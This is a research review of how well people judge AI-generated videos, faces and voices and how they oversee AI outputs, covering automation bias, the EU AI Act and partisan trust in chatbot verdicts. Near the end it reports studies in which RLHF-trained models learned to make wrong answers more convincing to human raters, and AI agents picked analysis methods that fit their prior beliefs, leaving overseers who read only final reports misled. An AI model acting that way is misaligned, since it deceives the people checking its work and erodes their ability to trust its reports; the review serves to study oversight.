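After each video, participants rated the chance that their answer was correct, from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%. These ratings averaged about 78%, 20 points above their actual accuracy. Because participants knew that half the videos were fake, being 78% confident meant treating an impression as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, when their accuracy justified about 1.4.

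At the end, participants also guessed how many of the 16 videos they had judged correctly, and earned £0.50 if they were within one. They still guessed too high (p = 0.009), but by much less. Based on the published test statistic, they probably overestimated by an average of half a video to one video, or about three to six percentage points.

The form of the question probably explains some of this difference. A person who is purely guessing should rate every answer at 50%, the bottom of the scale, so any mistake in the rating counts as overconfidence. The payment may also have made people think harder about the final guess. Köbis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on AI-written text in which overconfidence disappeared when people could earn money by judging their own ability accurately. People in 2021 overrated themselves, but the 20-point gap is probably an upper estimate.

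### Why low scorers look the most overconfident

In the same study, the people with the lowest scores overrated themselves most. This pattern is called the Dunning-Kruger effect, after two psychologists who argued that people bad at a task are also bad at noticing that they are. Köbis and colleagues caution that the pattern is often partly mechanical, because low scorers have more room to overrate themselves.

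There are two more reasons to be cautious about the correlation between score and overrating. First, overrating is the believed score minus the actual score, so a low actual score raises it automatically. Second, Köbis and colleagues found a correlation of −0.475, which is weaker than the −0.71 expected if people's beliefs had nothing to do with their scores and varied just as much.

Luck also has a large effect on short tests. If all 210 participants had been equally good at spotting deepfakes, chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, close to the actual 11.6. Most of the low scorers were therefore probably unlucky rather than unskilled, and people can't be expected to know that their guesses were unlucky.

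In a newer and larger experiment, *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 973 Americans in November 2025 and showed each of them 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half were real, and half came from video generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. Participants predicted beforehand how many they would get right, then rated their certainty after each clip.

On average, participants were almost perfectly calibrated. They predicted they would score 61.9% and scored 62.5%, with an average certainty of 63.7%. But when Xue and colleagues split them into quarters by score, the lowest quarter looked badly overconfident and the highest quarter underconfident. The table's last column gives a rough estimate of what each group would score on a second set of similar clips.

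| Group | Predicted score | Average certainty | Actual score | Likely score on a second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 59% | 62% | 45% | about 57% |
| Highest quarter | 64% | 67% | 82% | about 68% |

The estimate compares the spread of scores that luck alone would produce, about 11 points, with the actual spread of 13.7. On that basis, luck accounts for about 70% of the variation between people, and most of each group's distance from the average would disappear on a second test. The lowest quarter's prediction of 59% then looks about right. The calculation somewhat overstates the role of luck because it treats all the clips as equally hard, so some real difference in self-knowledge may remain.

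Participants overrated their rank by 13 places on average, guessing they would place 63rd from the bottom among 100 American adults. However, Xue and colleagues ranked them against one another rather than against American adults in general, and people who take online surveys may well be better at this task than the average adult.

### Confidently wrong about white faces

People's errors in identifying AI faces can be systematic. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed Nightingale and Farid's first experiment, in which people did no better than chance overall, and found that the results differed by the race of the face. Participants judged 69.5% of the white AI faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of the real white faces. For other faces, both figures were about 51%. Miller and colleagues think the cause is the generator's training data, which was about 69%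 white.

Next, 124 white Americans each judged 100 of the white faces and rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 100. The result was similar. They judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human. Their d' was −0.49, so they could detect a difference between the two kinds of face but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

To find out which features misled people, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people to rate the same faces on 14 qualities, without telling them that any were artificial. The AI faces were better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable, and viewers took these qualities as signs that a face was human. Viewers correctly treated attractiveness and symmetry as signs of AI, but these clues had less influence on their overall judgments. They did not use some other clues, such as how average the face was. A computer program that received only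 the 14 human ratings sorted the faces with 94% accuracy, so people could see the useful information but didn't know what it meant.

Participants who made more errors on AI faces were more confident in their judgments of those faces (a correlation of 0.39), which is the basis for the paper's claim that the least accurate people were the most confident. On real faces, people who made more errors were less confident (−0.24).

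A tendency to answer "human" could produce both results, since that answer is wrong for an AI face and right for a real one. The people who most often answered "human" were therefore more confident on both kinds of face, whether they were right or wrong. Xue and colleagues found a similar link in their videos, where overly certain people leaned towards "human-made". Miller's result may reflect a confident readiness to accept faces as real more than incompetence.

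Miller and colleagues also calculated meta-d', which measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It was negative for 59% of participants, who, like Ben, were more confident when wrong than when right. People with low d' also tended to have low meta-d', but this is partly built into the measure, since the two are equal for someone with perfect insight.

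The misleading features could explain the negative values. If confidence reflects how human a face looks, then people will confidently mistake a very well-proportioned AI face for a real one. They would be more confident when right on material where their clues work, and this pattern would reverse where the clues mislead them.

### Faces and voices

Other experiments on faces find that more confident people tend to be more accurate. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 1,667 adults judged real photographs and AI versions of them made in July 2025 with ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3. They were right 85% of the time and did not favour either answer. People who rated their own detection ability higher tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.38). Age may explain part of this correlation, because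 accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties, and younger people may also have felt more confident.

Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, found no link between confidence and accuracy among 54 people, who were right about 65% of the time. The paper gives the correlation as −0.46, but the p-value beside it (0.74) fits −0.046. Participants rated their confidence only once, at the end, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest relationship.

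The study by Ivory and colleagues, discussed earlier for its above-chance results on faces and voices, had a better design for this question because the same 172 people judged both. Participants saw 40 faces, half made with Adobe Firefly, and heard 40 recordings, half of them voice clones. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every answer.

| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.5% | 54.0% |
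| Sensitivity (d') | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Average confidence | 3.74 | 3.79 |
| Confidence when right | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Confidence when wrong | 3.51 | 3.74 |
| Insight (0.5 is chance) | 0.59 | 0.48 |

The insight score is the chance that a person's confidence ratings would pick out the right answer from one right answer and one wrong one. The score was modestly better than a coin toss for faces and slightly worse than a coin toss for voices. People's average confidence about voices was still a little higher when they were right, so the safest reading is that they had almost no insight into those judgments.

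People were as confident about voices as about faces, although they did barely better than chance on voices. Those who were more confident on one task also tended to be more confident on the other, and confidence on one explained 66% of the variation in confidence on the other. Skill on one task explained 2% of the variation in skill on the other, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.053). Someone who is good at spotting AI faces may therefore feel equally able to judge a voice on the phone, with little reason to.

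The evidence that skill doesn't carry over from one medium to another is weaker than it looks. The voice test used only 40 recordings and people scored close to chance, so luck probably accounts for most of the spread in voice scores. Even if the same people were truly best at both tasks, their scores would correlate at only about 0.4. The observed correlation was about 0.15, so a moderate shared ability is still possible. Ivory and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence of a general ability, and they advise courts and police not to assume that expertise with one medium applies to another.

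### Training people with exceptional face memory

Super-recognisers might be expected to be better both at spotting AI-generated faces and at judging their own accuracy. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested them on faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to the generator that Nightingale and Farid used. Some participants first had a five-minute lesson on flaws such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that meets the face oddly. They also practised on ten faces and learned the right answer after each.

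| Group | AI faces caught | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary participants, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Before training, ordinary participants did worse than chance at telling real faces from machine-made ones, as Miller's participants had. After training, they performed at chance. Super-recognisers performed at chance before training and moderately well after it. Training helped both groups by a similar amount.

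Training also removed the bias towards answering "real", so participants caught some of the extra fakes because they were more willing to answer "AI". Judging from the averages, super-recognisers called about 37% of real faces AI without training and 36% with it, while the share for ordinary participants rose from about 46% to 51%.

Gray and colleagues did not ask about confidence, so it is unknown whether the lesson made people better calibrated or only more confident. They cite work by Dunn and colleagues in which super-recognisers' confidence rose with their accuracy on faces from the older generator. Miller and colleagues worry that training on visual clues could worsen overconfidence as the clues go out of date, and suggest instead teaching people how unreliable their judgments are.

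### Too much confidence or too much doubt

A warning that lowers people's confidence helps only if they were overconfident. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) at the MIT Media Lab showed AI-generated videos to one group and human-made videos to a control group. Both groups, 100 people in total, then watched human-made videos. Those who had first seen AI-generated videos doubted the later, authentic ones more and were less confident in their judgments, even though the researchers had clearly disclosed that the earlier videos were AI-generated.

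Some of that doubt may be reasonable. People who have just seen how good AI video can be have learned that a realistic look is weak evidence, so they should be less sure. But the AI videos these viewers had just seen were clearly disclosed as AI. If they expected the same disclosure on any later AI video, its absence was a reason to think the later videos were real.

People can also be fooled while having doubts. *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* reports that 292 people in Britain more often judged AI-generated disinformation images authentic when the images looked realistic, but were less confident in those judgments. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked viewers' eye movements and concluded that people watch differently once they know a video could be fake, whether or not it is.

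Average confidence was 20 points above accuracy in the 2021 experiment and one point above it in the 2025 experiment. This does not show that people have become better at judging their own accuracy, because the experiments used different videos and different confidence scales. Xue's participants could give any number from 0 to 100. Some gave numbers below 50, which make no sense as the chance of being right when there are only two answers, and these low ratings pulled the average down.

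The evidence suggests that people are often about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, particularly when judging voices, or faces that look more human than real ones do. It doesn't support a general claim that people are now too sure or too doubtful. Lowering everyone's confidence by the same amount would not fix the problem, because people would doubt genuine recordings along with fakes, as Wolf's viewers did.

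In Xue's experiment, people who were overconfident in a judgment were more willing to share a clip they thought was human-made and less willing to share one they thought was AI-generated. Participants rated their confidence and their willingness to share one after the other, so this doesn't show that overconfidence affects sharing. If it does, it would help convincing fakes spread and keep some genuine videos from spreading.

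### Are people surer of verdicts they like?

None of these experiments tested whether people are more certain of a verdict they like than of one they dislike. Köbis used unknown actors, Miller used strangers' faces, and Xue used clips of scenes such as people cooking. Xue and colleagues found that Republicans were more overconfident than Democrats, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on two of the three measures. This was because Republicans scored lower but rated themselves about the same, and neither party had a reason to prefer one answer over the other for these clips.

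The closest evidence comes from Thaler, whose participants gave their trust in written messages as a probability, which is a rating of confidence. They trusted welcome messages nine points more than unwelcome ones. It is not known whether the same happens with video.

Confidence ratings could reveal motivated reasoning that verdicts alone would miss. Suppose two viewers watch a clip of a politician. Both start with a 50% prior that it is fake, and it looks slightly fake to both. One is indifferent to the politician, gives this impression the correct likelihood ratio of 1.5, and ends up 60% sure that the clip is fake. The other supports the politician, uses a ratio of 6, and ends up 86% sure. Both answer "fake", so researchers who recorded only their answers would find no difference between them.

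An unequal prior could produce the same gap. A viewer who began 80% sure that the clip was fake and weighed the impression correctly would also end at 86%. Randomly assigning participants to teams, as Hubeny and colleagues did, would rule this out if participants also rated their confidence after each verdict.

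## What follows for people who check AI outputs

Some people already know that a machine produced something and have to decide whether it is right. A caseworker may review a computed risk score, or a paid rater may choose the better of two chatbot answers. In human oversight, a person checks an AI system's output and can correct or reject it. If prior beliefs, out-of-date clues and appearance sway people who judge whether a video is real, they may also sway people who oversee AI.

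Judging whether media is machine-made differs enough from checking an AI's output that applying findings about the first task to the second needs separate evidence. Someone who can't tell a cloned voice from a real one may still notice that a benefits decision used the wrong income. Studies of people who have to weigh information from a machine provide more direct evidence.

### Officials and algorithmic advice

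Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine too readily. People show it when they act on a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts it with algorithm aversion, the tendency to give a machine's advice too little weight.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of teachers' performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, and a second experiment with 904 people gave the same result.

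In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They varied the teacher's ethnic background and found that people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

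The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal.

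None of the three experiments showed people deferring more to the algorithm than to experts. Selective adherence appeared once but did not replicate among officials. However, the test for automation bias only compared trust in algorithms with trust in experts, so it would not detect people who trust both too much to the same degree.

Police officers in a Dutch experiment also followed advice selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave them recommendations from a realistic mock crime-prediction system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and adding an explanation did not change their trust.

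Preferring advice that agrees with you isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer is 70% sure which of two districts a burglary will happen in, and both the officer and the system are right 70% of the time. If the system names the same district, the officer should become 84% sure. If it names the other, the officer's confidence should drop to 50%. Even an officer who reasons perfectly will therefore trust agreeable advice more. This is still a practical problem, because the system has the least influence when it contradicts a mistaken officer, which is when it could help most. Selten and colleagues similarly conclude that officers' discretion can correct faulty recommendations but also limits how far a fair system can correct officers' biases.

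Officials also need to know when to disagree. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research in which people were typically wrong when they departed from an algorithm's advice. It reports that police assigned to oversee an algorithm followed its incorrect advice. Judges in the United States often departed from algorithmic advice and usually made worse decisions when they did.

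*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes a more hopeful case at a child maltreatment hotline, where staff used a computed risk score to decide which calls to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the score when the tool displayed the wrong one. They had other information about each family, so they didn't have to judge the score by how it looked. The judges also had other information, so it doesn't guarantee good decisions, but the hotline shows that overseers can catch real errors.

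### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in education, credit scoring and asylum cases. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. The supplier must deliver the system in a way that lets overseers understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on that output, known in the article as automation bias.

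These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission proposed the delay because the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that companies need to follow.

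Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they found little in its drafting history to explain the choice. They think the duty to address this bias falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. A supplier controls a system's design and instructions, but the organisation using it controls workload, training and staffing, which also affect how much people rely on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law can plausibly extend the duty to that organisation, although Article 14 mentions only suppliers.

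Courts would struggle to enforce a duty about awareness. Bias usually becomes evident only across many decisions, so one bad decision seldom shows that an overseer relied too much on the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that experts would have to infer overreliance from the working conditions, for example from time stamps showing how long each review took. They worry that suppliers will treat the duty as a requirement to print a notice.

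A warning might do little to improve people's judgment even if everyone read it. In the deepfake experiments by Ternovski and colleagues, a general warning made people more likely to call any video fake but no better at telling real from fake. A warning about automation bias could likewise lead overseers to reject more of a system's output, including correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier raise this risk and suggest that the law may implicitly prefer overcorrection to letting machines decide.

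Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 9%. But a lookalike who fools one reviewer will often fool the other. Majority votes on r/RealOrAI had the same weakness because members shared a tendency to call real posts AI.

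### Partisans and machine verdicts

People often receive a machine's verdict on political news they already have feelings about. In Manghi's experiment in Rome, ideology was more strongly linked to error once participants saw an AI's estimates, but only 76 people took part. Larger experiments have found that machine verdicts sway people of every political leaning.

In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline: "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate". Other groups saw political bias ratings from Ground News, a service that classifies news coverage, or the same ratings reversed, or no rating.

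Within the ChatGPT group, ratings closely followed the labels. The published test statistics imply that the label accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.33), and its interaction with participants' politics for less than 1%. The interaction was statistically significant, so people of different leanings did respond differently to the labels, but only slightly.

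Some of the labels' apparent effect probably comes from the headlines themselves, since participants may already have doubted the ones ChatGPT labeled inaccurate. The paper's title also overstates the case against institutions, because Ground News ratings raised average accuracy scores slightly more than ChatGPT's labels did. The clearer difference is that people discounted Ground News ratings when the headline clashed with their politics, while ChatGPT's labels had more even effects.

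Hoq and colleagues also found less party bias than their summary suggests. Their regression shows a gain of 2.13 points for headlines that matched the reader's politics, but this applies to moderates, for whom a matching headline is a centrist one. The adjustments for liberals (−2.14) and conservatives (−2.03) bring their gain almost to zero. A match had an even weaker effect on willingness to share a headline. This effect was strongest when ChatGPT's label was vague. People were nearly twice as likely to share a "somewhat accurate" headline if it suited their side, perhaps because a vague verdict leaves more room for preferences.

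Party has a larger effect when people can pick their checker. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and the other right-leaning ones, each with instructions to reflect the matching ideology. Participants weren't told the bots' politics but saw example outlets, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Breitbart and Fox News for the other.

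When 293 Americans chose between a left bot and a right bot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right one. Moderates also preferred the left bot, with 75.4% picking it, so its appeal didn't come only from party, and perhaps the reputation of its outlets helped. Compared with moderates, conservatives were about 40 points more likely to pick their own side's bot, while liberals were only about 13 points more likely.

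Choosing a checking bot for its agreeable sources is not necessarily motivated reasoning. Someone who sincerely believes that Fox News is more accurate than MSNBC should pick the bot that uses Fox News. The choice still matters for oversight, because people who choose a tool this way are less likely to encounter objections.

The bots' politics mattered much less once people were using the bots. In the first experiment, 412 people rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, questioned each bot about four of the headlines, and rated each headline again. In the second, people used the bot they had chosen. The table shows the average change in trust.

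| Headline | Bot's verdict | Both bots, 412 people | Chosen bot, 293 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts moved trust in the right direction among both liberals and conservatives. In the first experiment, a bot from the other side was less persuasive only when it confirmed a true headline that clashed with the participant's politics. For a headline four points from the participant on a seven-point political scale, the regression implies that a bot also four points away raised trust by about 0.4 points less than a like-minded one. For headlines close to a participant's own views, the pattern may reverse, as if confirming a headline inconvenient for its own side made the bot more convincing, but a direct comparison of the groups found no significant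 difference there.

He et al. also report that corrections in the second experiment reduced trust less when a false headline was congenial, which they treat as another sign of partisanship. However, the coefficient they give is for political distance and is positive, which would mean that trust fell less for uncongenial headlines. The result is too unclear to count for or against motivated reasoning.

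Wrong verdicts were a more serious problem than partisanship. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. People were better at resisting a bot that called a false headline true, which raised trust only about a third to three-fifths as much as a correct verdict lowered it. Believing the bots was usually sensible, since even at its least accurate, the right-leaning bot labelled 80% of true headlines and 85% of false ones correctly. Its "false" verdict was therefore at least four times as likely for a false headline as for a true one. But participants apparently had little ability to tell which verdicts were wrong.

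### Telling people that the machine is biased

Politicians increasingly accuse AI companies of taking sides. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how such accusations affect a chatbot's influence. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed the question with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

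Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's views. A second group read this and also saw true information linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. A third read a general warning that AI systems can be biased, and a fourth read nothing.

Among people who had read no warning, the conversation with ChatGPT reduced agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The reduction was 0.93 points after the party warning and 0.86 points, or 28% smaller, after the version that mentioned Altman. The share of people who abandoned their view completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning had almost no effect. Every group talked to the same model with the same instructions, so ChatGPT's reputation alone changed how much weight people gave to its arguments.

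People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning better than a loss of interest in what the chatbot said. But the warning did not have a larger effect on strong partisans or on people who distrusted the other party, as it should have if it worked by stirring party loyalty. The effect also didn't depend on whether the misconception belonged to the person's own party.

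Anyone who learns that an adviser is biased against them has reason to question its arguments. The evidence therefore fits a sensible loss of trust at least as well as it fits motivated reasoning. To tell the two apart, a study would have to warn readers that ChatGPT is biased towards their own party. A reader who only wanted accuracy would discount its arguments after that warning too, while a partisan might welcome the warning.

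Someone who doubts a tool may examine its output more carefully, but in this experiment doubt also helped people hold on to mistaken beliefs. A rumour about a tool's politics could lead some overseers to ignore its good advice and others to follow its bad advice.

### People who rate model answers

Developers use people's ratings to train chatbots, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters' mistakes can therefore become part of the model. If raters approve of answers that merely look right, training will favour answers that look right.

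In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The tasks were questions about long passages and programming problems. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

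Nobody had told the model to deceive, and raters had no stake in the answers, so their judgments reflected appearance rather than motivated reasoning. Appearance also seems to influence people when they prefer fluent AI debate answers to what the panellists really said, or trust synthetic faces a little more than real ones.

Wen's study used old models, and its raters worked under tight time limits. More recent experiments by He and colleagues used a much stronger model, although they didn't study training. The bots cited at least three sources in most answers and gave reasons, and participants could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. Participants still followed many wrong verdicts. A wrong answer with citations and an explanation can look as well supported as a right one unless the reader opens the sources.

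Raters also judge whether an answer is politically fair, and their own politics might affect that judgment. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought most of the models leaned left, and Republicans saw a stronger lean.

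Democrats and Republicans both saw a left-wing slant, which suggests that they were responding to something in the answers, because Democrats have no obvious motive to see that slant. Republicans saw more of it, which could come from motive or from a different idea of where the centre is. A developer who trains a model to seem neutral has to decide whose centre to use, and if most raters come from one party, they would make that decision without anyone noticing.

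### How far the comparison holds

Overseers often have advantages that viewers of a viral clip lack. Most are not defending a political party. Many can compare the output with a reference, and having one also helped people spot AI pictures of celebrities. Overseers can train for the task and learn over time which of their decisions were wrong.

Feedback helps only when checkers receive it and the clue they rely on still works, and it did little for people judging AI-written profiles. Checkers are free of one source of bias when no political party is involved, but the studies of Dutch citizens and police officers show that stereotypes and professional intuition can take its place.

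Oversight is also harder than in most laboratory tests, because about half the test items are usually fake, while a useful AI system is right most of the time. Suppose 5% of a system's outputs are wrong. The formula given earlier for the best leaning then predicts how many of those errors an overseer should catch if they reason perfectly from what they can see. The table's second column assumes that passing a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a correct one, and the last two columns assume it is ten times as bad.

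| Overseer's sensitivity (d') | Errors caught, equal costs | Errors caught, costly errors | Correct outputs rejected, costly errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 44% | 13% |
| 2 | 32% | 75% | 9% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 4% |

An overseer with a d' of 1 detects errors better than most people detect deepfakes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 outputs contain errors. If approving a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a correct one, this overseer should approve nearly everything. That would look like automation bias to an observer, but it is the best policy when the overseer's impression is weak and errors are rare. If missing an error is much worse, the overseer should reject more, catching 22 of the 50 errors and rejecting about 120 correct outputs. Urging the overseer to be more vigilant would mainly lead them to reject more correct outputs.

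Better evidence therefore helps most. A programmer can run code against tests, an editor can look up a citation, and someone checking a calculation can repeat it with different software. These checks, like a reverse image search for a photograph, don't depend on appearance. They raise d' to levels that people rarely reach by looking.

The advantages of oversight shrink when there is no answer key to check an output against. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that, under its supplier's rule, should invite candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If it invites four of ten men and three of ten women, it breaks the rule, because the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer may still think the shortlist was fair, and discrimination law may set a different standard from both. In cases like this, the overseer's beliefs about men and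 women have as much room to affect the verdict as a partisan's beliefs about Obama.

Evidence for other remedies is thinner, and much of it comes from older kinds of automation. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research finding that automation bias fell when operators had less to keep in mind, and that people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites evidence that accountability helps, and that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely on advice more. These findings support giving checkers smaller caseloads and making a named person responsible for each decision. Accountability may work less well when the people an official answers to prefer one result, as an elected judge's voters may.

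Explanations look less promising, since they didn't change the Dutch police officers' trust. They may even do harm if a persuasive explanation accompanies a wrong answer. Warnings have had mixed results across the deepfake experiments and DiGiuseppe and Robison's study. The remedy Article 14 seems most likely to produce is a notice about automation bias, but none of the studies described here tests whether such a notice helps overseers catch more errors without also rejecting more good outputs.

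### AI agents as checkers

If people are poor at checking, another AI system could do some of it. It doesn't get tired and can run hundreds of tests, but it can also have strong prior beliefs. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested how such beliefs affect data analysis by four agents: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

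Yang gave the agents identical numbers under different labels. In the medical task, an agent received 20,000 invented health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed "exposure X". Other tasks concerned fraud in an election, labelled as taking place in the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country, and the chance that an invasion would succeed. Yang first measured which claims each agent found more likely, and all four thought alcohol was a more likely cause of cancer than the vaccine. The main experiment had 1,800 runs.

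In all three tasks, agents answered "yes" most often when the label matched their prior beliefs and least often when it conflicted with them. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception because its yes-or-no answers barely changed in the medical and invasion tasks.

A good analyst may also use prior knowledge. There is strong outside evidence that alcohol causes throat cancer, so someone who wanted the truth could reasonably need less evidence from one dataset to believe it. To look for something beyond the use of prior knowledge, Yang examined how the agents reached their conclusions.

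In the first set of medical records, the exposure did raise the risk. An agent would find this if it adjusted for the characteristics patients had before the exposure. If it also adjusted for follow-up visits and medication, which came after the exposure, the estimated harm would shrink and might vanish. Yang then made a second set in which the exposure was harmless but the same unsuitable adjustment made it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent based its final answer on the unsuitable adjustment.

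| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that sincerely thought the adjustment suited vaccines but not alcohol would have used it for vaccines in both sets of records. Gemini and GLM instead used it more for vaccines when it hid harm and more for alcohol when it created harm. Claude used it often for the vaccine in the first set and never in the second. The agents also tended to keep working longer after a correct analysis gave a result that conflicted with their prior beliefs.

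Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which is about right, since Gemini's 8% is only four runs out of 50 and the pattern was weaker in the election and invasion tasks. Yang's definition is also broader than the usual one for people. It covers any selective handling of evidence that favours what an agent already believes, whether or not the agent wants that belief to be true. Psychologists would call much of this confirmation bias, and the experiment doesn't show that an agent preferred one answer for any reason except its prior.

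Clearer instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the original task, GLM-5.2 found the exposure harmful in every run when it was alcohol and in 12% of runs when it was the vaccine, a gap of 88 percentage points. Telling the agent which effect to estimate cut the gap to 72 points, and adding that the visits and medication came after the exposure cut it to 54. A human overseer could apply the same remedy by deciding how to judge an output before seeing it, although Yang tested the clearer instructions on only one agent.

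A person who reads only an agent's final report would see a credible-looking estimate and might not learn that the agent had first found the opposite. Yang therefore recommends that overseers examine the steps of an analysis as well as its conclusion. The experiment also suggests an easier check, which is rerunning the analysis with the names removed. If replacing "vaccine" with "exposure X" changes the answer, the answer depended on something besides the data.

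A second AI checker would help less than it seems to if it shares the first one's beliefs. Yang's four agents came from four companies, yet they ranked the claims in the same order in 11 of 12 comparisons. If two agents both doubt that a vaccine could cause cancer, they may make the same mistake, and a human overseer who shares that doubt has little reason to question their agreement.
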